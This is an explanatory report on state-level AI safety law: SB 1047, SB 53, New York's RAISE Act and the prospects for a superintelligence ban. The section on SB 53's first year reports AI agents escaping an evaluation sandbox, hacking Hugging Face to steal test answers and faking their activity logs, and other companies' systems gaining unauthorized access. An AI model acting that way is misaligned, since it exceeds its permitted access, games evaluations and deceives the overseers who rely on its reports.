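# Could a US state be the first to prohibit superintelligence?

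## What a state ban on superintelligence would mean

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human cognitive ability in every domain, including science, strategy and persuasion. A state ban would be a law in which a US state, such as California or New York, forbids anyone under its jurisdiction to develop such a system. No state has one as of early December 2026. Several states have transparency laws, which require AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but do not forbid any model.

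Supporters of a ban mostly argue that humans could lose control of superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Sanders on a system that "could act independently of human control". In the same article, an OpenAI safety researcher who backs the bill says that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", and that nobody should be playing such games. Opponents do not want to give up the potential benefits or let another country reach them first. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, describes a Trump administration determined to win an AI race with China and remove rules that might slow American companies.

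Any ban needs a definition that a court can apply, and such a definition is hard to write. The federal bill that Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A calculator exceeds human ability at arithmetic, so under the first test a judge would have to decide how much of human cognition a system must surpass. The second test could cover a system that is worse than people at most tasks but very good at a few dangerous ones. Both tests depend on what a finished system can do, but a ban on development has to apply before the system is finished.

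Most state bills on advanced AI avoid the problem by regulating frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, which they identify by the amount of computation used in training. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, a number that a developer can estimate before training starts. But it may become a poor measure of danger. When a 2024 California bill combined this threshold with a training cost of $100 million, critics objected that a fixed threshold might come to cover routine models while missing smaller ones that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A proposed ballot measure on file with the California Attorney General would instead have a new state commission set a capability threshold by regulation.

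A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. Some laws add a revenue test to single out large developers. The California Legislative Analyst's Office describes the state's large developers as generally having "substantial annual revenue". California requires them to publish yearly safety frameworks, in addition to the reporting duties that apply more widely.

### From disclosure to prohibition

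State powers over a developer run from mild to severe:

- Disclosure. The developer must publish or report something. California's SB 53 of 2025 makes the largest frontier developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, in the summary of the Governor of California (2026).
- Mandatory audit. Someone outside the company must check its conduct. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, requires an independent audit every year, according to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of bills.
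- Approval before release. Nobody may put a system into use until the state agrees. The New York State Assembly's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (2025), a bill that failed, would have required a license to operate "high-risk" AI in the state.
- Stop power. An official may delay, restrict or shut down a particular model or training run. The same New York bill would have let the Department of State issue stop orders.
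- Cap on a method of development. The state limits one way of building AI, whatever the result. The main candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own more capable successors with little or no human input; California's 2026 plan includes limits on it.
- Prohibition. A standing rule forbids a kind of AI, and no official has to decide anything case by case. The federal bill is of this type: the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* lists prison terms of up to 20 years for people who violate it.

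If the state does nothing, a developer must wait under a licensing law but can carry on under a stop power. To use a stop power, an official has to notice the training run, judge it dangerous and act against what may be one of the state's biggest employers, possibly within days. A prohibition takes that decision away from the official, though somebody must still prove to a court that the system is a superintelligence.

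Real statutes mix these types, and their wording can make a modest requirement look like a ban. Illinois's SB 315, for example, forbids anyone to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. State laws on frontier models have stayed relatively mild. CSIS compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest approaches failed, while more modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. An earlier California bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but none of the newer bills CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes that requirement.

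### Why states, and which states

States have moved into this area because Congress has not. Cappelletti reports that Congress has done little to rein in the industry, and no comprehensive federal AI law exists. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, from the bill-tracking firm MultiState, counted fewer than 200 state AI bills in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. The law firm Goodwin (2026) put the 2026 figure above 1,500. Companies have begun to treat state legislation as a substitute for federal law. OpenAI supported SB 315 in a statement carried by Capitol City Now, an Illinois news site, and described state efforts as helping to create a "de facto nationwide" approach.

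A state ban on superintelligence would restrict model development, and it is unclear whether states are the right level of government to do that. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) argue that local rules suit markets that differ from place to place, and that many uses of AI fit this description. They think model development is instead a national market that benefits from uniform rules, because it has huge up-front costs, low costs for each additional customer, and much the same product everywhere. But they allow that a state may reasonably act first when gridlock makes national action implausible, perhaps to force Congress to respond.

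California is the state that matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned, calls the state the "epicenter of global AI innovation". But a headquarters is only one of a company's ties to a state, and each tie gives the state a different kind of power over the company.

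A state's courts can hear nearly any claim against a company headquartered there, but the head office is also the easiest thing for the company to move, at least on paper. Researchers give a state more leverage. It can regulate work done inside its borders, so a law against "developing" superintelligence applies to them directly. To escape it, a company would have to persuade hundreds of specialists to relocate. Data centers need land, electricity and permits, and inspectors can visit them, but they are often in a different state from the head office and the researchers. For example, an engineer in San Francisco can start a training run on machines in Texas. Even a state with no AI industry can forbid sales to its residents, wherever the seller is, but the seller can comply by blocking those residents and go on developing as before.

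The New York licensing bill relied on several of these connections to the state. It would have barred anyone from developing a prohibited system "in whole or in part" within the state, which would have covered a New York team working on one component of a larger project. It would also have barred operating such a system in the state or making it accessible to people there.

### How a state makes a law, and what can displace it

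In nearly every state, a bill must pass two chambers of the legislature and then go to the governor, who can sign or veto it. In California and New York, the legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Most states run two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years, and a bill left unfinished when the session ends must be reintroduced. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026) notes that 46 legislatures were due to open in 2026, while those of Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas meet only every other year.

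California has a second route, the ballot initiative. Supporters of a proposed law collect signatures, and if they gather enough, voters decide whether to pass it. The governor cannot veto the result. New York has no such procedure, so a ban there would have to pass the legislature.

States have a general authority, called the police power, to make laws for the health, safety, morals and welfare of the people within their borders. A state therefore doesn't need a clause in the US Constitution that permits it to ban something, whereas Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists. The legal obstacles to a state ban thus come from outside the state.

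Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. It has three forms. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject, as it did in 1978 for airline "rates, routes, or services". In field preemption, Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left no room for state rules, even ones that agree with the federal rules. Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. Congress cannot preempt state law simply by ordering states not to regulate. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a Supreme Court holding that it must also create a federal scheme that regulates the private actors concerned.

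The other obstacle, the dormant Commerce Clause, can apply even where Congress has passed no law. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have inferred that this limits what states can do themselves. Courts almost always strike down state laws that discriminate against businesses from other states, and they can also strike down a law that treats all businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

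### What states have considered so far

As of December 5, 2026, no state has enacted a ban on superintelligence, and no known state bill would ban it by name. The second claim is less certain, because an obscure bill among more than 1,500 could easily be missed. Steptoe's tracker, for instance, covers selected bills in only five states and stops at August 3, 2026.

The timing makes it somewhat less likely that a bill has been overlooked. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), dated September 3, describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. By then, legislators in California and New York had finished their regular sessions for the year. Most states start new sessions in January 2027. No superintelligence ban has surfaced among the bills filed early for those sessions, but much of the early filing is still to come.

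States have generally been willing to ban things involving AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins count 22 states that in 2024 barred the use of AI to generate child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery. In May 2026 the California Senate passed SB 867, a bill to prohibit the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots until 2031. These measures forbid a use or a product, while bills aimed at the most capable or dangerous systems have mostly regulated them instead. Connecticut's SB 5 regulates frontier developers, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by the startup advocacy group Engine. Vermont's H.341, *An act relating to creating oversight and safety standards*, would set safety standards for "inherently dangerous" AI.

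The closest thing to a ban on developing advanced AI is New York's licensing bill, A 3356, which Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and colleagues introduced in January 2025. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* has an earlier version from October 2023 that died after referral to the science and technology committee. The 2025 bill went to the same committee. Legilist's *A 3356* shows its last action there on January 7, 2026, and Steptoe lists it as failed.

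The bill's final part would have forbidden anyone to develop or operate five kinds of system in New York: those that manipulate people subliminally in ways likely to harm them, that inflict physical or emotional harm without lawful justification, that predict people's behavior and act on the prediction against their interests, that take or spread private data illegally, and that serve as autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Knowingly operating one would have been a felony. A developer ordered to cease by the secretary of state would have had to stop before requesting a hearing. The secretary could have permitted a forbidden system after a public hearing if the state developed and used it or oversaw it continuously.

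None of the five items on the list is superintelligence. The list covers what a system does, so a machine far more capable than any human would have been lawful if it had a license and did none of these things. Another clause came closer to a ban by requiring the Department of State to write rules designed to prevent the creation of AI systems able to cause substantial harm to the public or to society at large "without justification". A determined official might have read this as authority to ban superintelligence by regulation, though a court could well have required clearer authorization from the legislature for such a large step.

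The bill's proposed findings also gave a reason for forbidding development outright instead of policing use. Once the source code of a sufficiently dangerous system exists, according to the findings, people outside New York and outside the United States may get hold of it, and no law or technology can then reliably prevent its misuse, so the state has a compelling interest in preventing the system's creation. This argument fits superintelligence better than it fits most of the five systems on the list. It also shows why acting alone is difficult for a state, because code written in another state or country would put New Yorkers in the same danger.

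## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California's legislature tried to impose binding duties on AI developers before it settled for disclosure. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It would have required companies to prepare for catastrophe before training a very large model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks but leaves nearly all decisions about those risks to them.

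### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", defined as those whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices. The bill also covered companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) if the extra work took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, but it could not have lowered the $100 million floor, so a dangerous model that cost less than that to train would have stayed outside the bill.

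Most of the bill's duties depended on its definition of "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, which is roughly what AI researchers mean by loss of control. Other harms that were similarly serious also counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere did not.

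SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before it started training a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training run, the model itself, and every copy or modified version under the developer's control. The clause would not have let an official order a shutdown, and it would not have covered copies that outsiders had already downloaded. Similarly, companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

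The developer would also have needed a written safety and security protocol before training. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. It also had to say when the developer would shut a model down and address the possibility that someone could use the model to create another dangerous one. The developer would have published a redacted copy, and the state attorney general could have demanded the full version. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

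The clause in SB 1047 that came closest to a prohibition would have barred developers from using or releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Training and evaluating the model were exempt, so a company could probably have built a model that was too dangerous to release, kept it and continued testing it, although other clauses required reasonable care to keep covered models from posing such risks. The clause would arguably have barred a developer from using a dangerous model to design its successor, a form of recursive self-improvement, because that use goes beyond training or evaluating the model itself. But it applied only to models that posed an unreasonable risk, so SB 1047 would have allowed a superintelligence if its developer could make a good case that it was safe.

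The developer would have judged first which risks were unreasonable, and the attorney general could have challenged that judgment in court. Where a violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the bill's maximum civil penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30 percent for later violations. If that compute had cost $100 million, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have asked for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Injunctions mattered more than the fines because a judge could have used one to block a release before anyone was hurt.

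### The lobbying and the veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate agreed to the final version the next day. Michigan Public (2024) reported that legislators passed it "overwhelmingly". Gizmodo's *California Governor Vetoes AI Bill Aimed at Preventing Catastrophic Harms* reported that technology firms, celebrities, billionaires and AI workers then spent weeks lobbying the governor for and against the bill.

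San Francisco Public Press, a local news organization, counted 165 companies and organizations that registered opposition to the bill. OpenAI's leaders also opposed it. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, later recounted that eight members of Congress from California had taken the unusual step of writing to Newsom about a state bill, and had called its concerns "hypothetical". Supporters included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Some critics called the bill science fiction. Wiener responded by telling KQED that people were already trying to shut down power grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether AI would make this easier.

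Newsom's main stated objection was to regulating models by their size. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) argues that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest ones could give the public a "false sense of security". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes another of his objections, that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one.

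The objection about small models calls for a wider law, while the one about basic functions calls for a narrower one. The second also fits poorly with the dangers on Wiener's list, since a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can do so even if most customers use it to draft emails. The objection to size cannot have been decisive, because SB 53, which Newsom signed, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on companies with large revenues. The two bills differ mainly in what they require developers to do.

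Newsom did not object in principle to a state acting alone. In his veto message, as quoted by Legal Dive, he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, provided it was based on evidence. He also wrote that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The legislature did not override the veto.

### From the expert report to SB 53

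In September 2024, Newsom sought advice from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025. The report took no position on any bill. It held that legislators could act on modeling, simulations and the history of other technologies without waiting for AI to do visible harm, a looser standard of evidence than the veto message might suggest. It also treated thresholds based on computing power as imperfect but often necessary.

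The report's motto was "trust but verify". Companies would publish what they knew about their models' risks, and others would check it through third-party evaluations, whistleblowers and incident reporting. The group hoped these rules would produce evidence for better policy later.

Wiener turned this advice into SB 53. In July 2025, shortly after the US Senate rejected a federal moratorium on state AI laws, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened the bill. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the additions. Large developers would undergo a yearly outside audit from 2030, which would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. They would also have to disclose whether they could shut down their models, and explain why they released any model that posed a catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would instead have required them to be able to shut down their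 models and forbidden such releases.

The bill then lost many of these provisions in two rounds of amendments. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides behind closed doors which bills go forward, released a weaker version on August 29, and dozens of further changes followed on September 5. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the cuts and gives "opposition concerns" as the reason. The amendments removed the audits, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors. The attorney general could no longer update the definition of a covered developer, and the Department of Technology could only recommend that the legislature change it.

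Nobody has taken responsibility for particular cuts. Wiener's communications director told San Francisco Public Press that the talks involved the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the paper asked who wanted which edit, Wiener's office said it could not answer.

Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties over the previous year. Two new political committees had also formed to fight AI regulation, one run by Meta and the other backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while several trade groups said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further. The bill won its final votes 57–7 in the Assembly on September 12 and 29–8 in the Senate the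 next day. Newsom signed it on September 29, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

The table follows the main duties from one bill to the next.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, summer 2025 | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down its models | Developer must disclose whether it can | No mention |
| Release of a model with catastrophic risks | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Developer must explain its decision | Developer must summarize its risk assessments |
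| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) again sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large, and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. San Francisco Public Press identified five companies that met both tests when Newsom signed the bill: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

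The law concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

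Each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it handles these risks, and review it every year. The framework must cover, for example, how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous and how it protects model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It must also cover models the company uses internally, including ones that might get around its oversight. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of this.

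But a developer must comply with its own framework. If it promises to halt training when a model reaches a certain capability and then carries on, the attorney general can sue. A voluntary commitment to stop is therefore legally binding until the company revises its framework, which it may do if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send its assessments of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and these stay confidential. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

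The whistleblower rules forbid retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must provide an anonymous channel for such reports. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) criticized the late amendments for this reason in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

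Only the attorney general can sue over SB 53's disclosure rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company that just meets the revenue test, that is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 also does not expressly grant the power to seek an injunction against a developer.

### The first year

A serious test came within months. In June and July 2026, during one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) exploited a software flaw to reach the internet. They then hacked Hugging Face, another technology company, to steal the answers to the evaluation. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, and agents faked parts of their activity logs.

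OpenAI did not have to report the hack to the state. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Most categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Because of the faked logs, the case is arguably closer to that threshold than Snow's answer suggests. The statute excludes deception during an evaluation only if the developer designed the evaluation to elicit it, and OpenAI was testing hacking skills.

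The July 2025 draft would have been easier to apply. It counted any loss of control that damaged property, and it counted deception even if the deception did not demonstrate an increased risk. Amendments removed both features. Wiener believes SB 1047 would also have covered the incident. This is plausible because its definition included a model acting on its own without a user's request, but the state would still have had to show that the incident increased the risk of a critical harm.

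Anthropic and Meta later reported that their own systems had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations, and SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" reportable.

It is also hard to tell whether companies are following the rest of the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted this problem. The state has no systematic way to check what companies tell it, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

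Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face hack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His department is also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026.

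*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with twelve co-authors, is the fullest study of how to put the law into practice, and it is more hopeful. It calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But it recommends that California build up independent evaluation, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the prospect of recursive self-improvement. The legislature weakened the first two in 2025. Its co-authors know the subject from the inside, so they have both expertise and a stake in the law's reputation. One of them, Cuéllar, co-led the 2025 expert group and now works at Anthropic, and another has moved to the state office that receives the incident reports.

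Better evidence should be available soon. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must publish one of whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology must say by that date whether the definitions of frontier models and developers need to change.

### First step or price?

Many of SB 53's supporters see disclosure as the first step toward stronger rules. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) described the law as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. On this view, legislators need to learn what the models can do before they can justify limits on them. A less flattering view is that Wiener gave up binding limits and settled for disclosure because he could not otherwise have gotten any law enacted.

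The text of the two bills suggests that lawmakers were responding to opposition more than waiting for evidence before they imposed limits. Audits and broader incident reports produce evidence, so lawmakers who wanted it would have had good reason to keep them. They cut both, and the committee's analysis attributes the cuts to opposition. At a hearing on September 11, 2025, Wiener called the result "very light touch".

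Events in 2026 give the other view some support, because binding rules returned to the agenda. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). His spokesperson says that SB 53 was always meant to change as threats changed.

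However, the evidence that moved them came from OpenAI's own disclosure and from outside researchers, not through SB 53. OpenAI chose to give the researchers access on the condition that they not examine how well its safeguards had worked. California would probably have learned the same facts without the law. SB 53 did help in a smaller way, by giving legislators an agency to question and a specific definition to fix.

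California settled on disclosure mostly as a compromise, and an accident then reopened the question of limits. The compromise left room for stricter state laws, since SB 53 blocks only new local rules on the same risks. But it delayed state AI policy, which a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up by about two years. That delay was tolerable when the accident was a break-in at another company. People who want to ban superintelligence fear an accident that nobody can undo, and in their view stricter rules passed only after something goes wrong may come too late.

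Even Wiener has not asked for a ban. In September 2026, while running for Congress with hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from Anthropic and OpenAI employees, he joined other lawmakers in calling for frontier companies to slow down, but did not call for a full pause. "The genie is out of the bottle," he told Mission Local, pointing out that anyone can already download and modify open models, many of them from overseas.

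## New York's RAISE Act and its proposed successor

In June 2025, while California was negotiating SB 53, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, but only after lawmakers agreed to replace it with a version that closely follows SB 53. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027. In late October 2026, two legislators proposed a successor, RAISE Act 2.0, which would let the state limit how much computing power a developer uses.

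### The clause on unreasonable risk

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the original Act. The text that passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. It had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. This definition would have covered a superintelligence that killed people on its own initiative, but might not have covered one that gained control of much of the economy by lawful means.

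The clause closely resembled the one in California's SB 1047 and had the same limits. A company could have trained and tested a superintelligence, however dangerous. But "deploy" included using a model as well as releasing it, so the company could not have used a model with unreasonable risks internally, and arguably could not have used it to build its next model.

The law firm Fisher Phillips described the clause as an "Absolute Prohibition on Deployment if High Risk Exists" in *New York Poised to Enact First of Its Kind AI Safety Law*. That is too strong, because the bill prohibited unreasonable risks, not high ones. American courts often decide whether a risk is unreasonable by weighing it against the benefits of the activity and the cost of precautions. A developer could therefore have argued that a model likely to cure major diseases justified some chance of catastrophe.

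*New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, objected that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. But the developer would have decided first, and the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that the developer was wrong. A judge who agreed could have imposed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could also have issued an injunction to keep the model off the market.

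State legislatures have come this close to a prohibition twice, counting SB 1047. New York's bill was milder than California's in other respects. It required no outside audit and, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, no "kill switch". But it covered some smaller models that SB 1047 might have missed. Developers often train a cheap model to imitate an expensive one, a technique called distillation, and the New York bill covered the cheaper model if the computing used to train it cost more than $5 million. This partly addressed Newsom's objection that small models can be dangerous too.

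### How the clause disappeared

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act six months after the legislature passed it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported on December 11 that she had sent back a draft that replaced the whole act with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53. The sponsors won back some provisions in the talks that followed, but the final law keeps the structure of her draft.

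Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature amend it early the next year, as New York governors often do. According to the law firm Cooley's analysis, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), she attached a memo that set out this condition and raised concerns about the bill. Publicly, she said the law built on California's framework and gave leading technology states a common benchmark while the federal government lagged behind.

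Companies had lobbied hard against the bill. The sponsors' press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), called the signing a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". Hochul also had a reason to copy California, since a company that already complied with SB 53 would find it harder to complain about a patchwork of state rules. That complaint had recently gained support in Washington. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that Hochul was the first governor to sign such a law after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws earlier that month.

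The replacement, introduced in January 2026 as S 8828, repeals the June text and replaces it with new text. The version printed by the New York State Senate requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it reviews the risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. That version contains no rule against deploying a model with unreasonable risks, so a developer that follows its own framework may release the model.

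Several smaller changes point the same way. "Deploy" now refers only to giving outsiders access to a model. The act no longer requires safeguards against unreasonable risks or expressly empowers the attorney general to seek an injunction. The maximum penalty fell by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that distilled models are no longer covered. The heaviest duties now depend on a company's revenue rather than its spending on training, with the same $500 million threshold as in California.

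New York's final law is stricter than California's in a few ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and large developers will fund the office. It may consider additional reporting requirements without new legislation, but it cannot use this power to forbid a model.

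Under one section, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement lists details such as the company's addresses, major owners and contact people. Despite its wording, the section is far from a prohibition, since the office has no authority to reject a company for having dangerous models. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any other penalties and the fees it owes.

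The original prohibition seems to have been in force for only eight days. The June text, which forbade anyone to deploy a frontier model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, dates the legislature's final vote on the replacement to March 11 and Hochul's signature to March 27. Developers had little reason to change their plans, since both chambers had voted to repeal the prohibition before it took effect.

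### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan while the governor considered his bill. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, named him as its first target. It had more than $100 million in commitments to spend on races around the country.

The announcement was also a warning to other legislators. It came before Hochul had signed anything, and the bill's sponsor was the committee's first target in the country. A legislator considering sponsoring a ban on superintelligence, which would cost the industry far more than the RAISE Act, could expect at least as much opposition.

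But some New York legislators kept working on AI despite the campaign. Bores went on to sponsor a law on chatbots for minors, which Hochul signed on October 28, 2026. Gounardes proposed a stronger version of the RAISE Act with Assembly member Jordan Wright. This is weak evidence that the warning failed, because any legislators who decided to avoid the subject left no record of that decision.

### What the law will do in 2027

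The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) administers the law. On November 10, 2026, it opened a website for developers to register, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The public will also be able to report incidents, but not to read companies' reports, because the state's public records law does not apply to them. Starting in 2028, DIGIT must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly summary that does not identify the companies.

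New York has also copied SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so a break-in like OpenAI's at Hugging Face could go unreported in New York for the same reason it did in California. The June text was somewhat broader because it included a model acting without a user's request, if the incident gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

### RAISE Act 2.0

Gounardes and Wright introduced the new bill, S10731, shortly before the November election. Gounardes said it was "time to rein in the AI arms race". StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) and BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* describe its main provisions, which the table compares with those of the two earlier texts.

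| | Passed in June 2025 | Takes effect in 2027 | RAISE 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers that spent over $1 billion on development in three years |
| Dangerous models | No deployment if the risk is unreasonable | Company follows its own framework | Attorney general can ask a court to restrict deployment |
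| Limits on computing | None | None | DIGIT can impose them |
| Outside examination | Not required | Not required | By examiners with a state license |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million a day, then $3 million a day |

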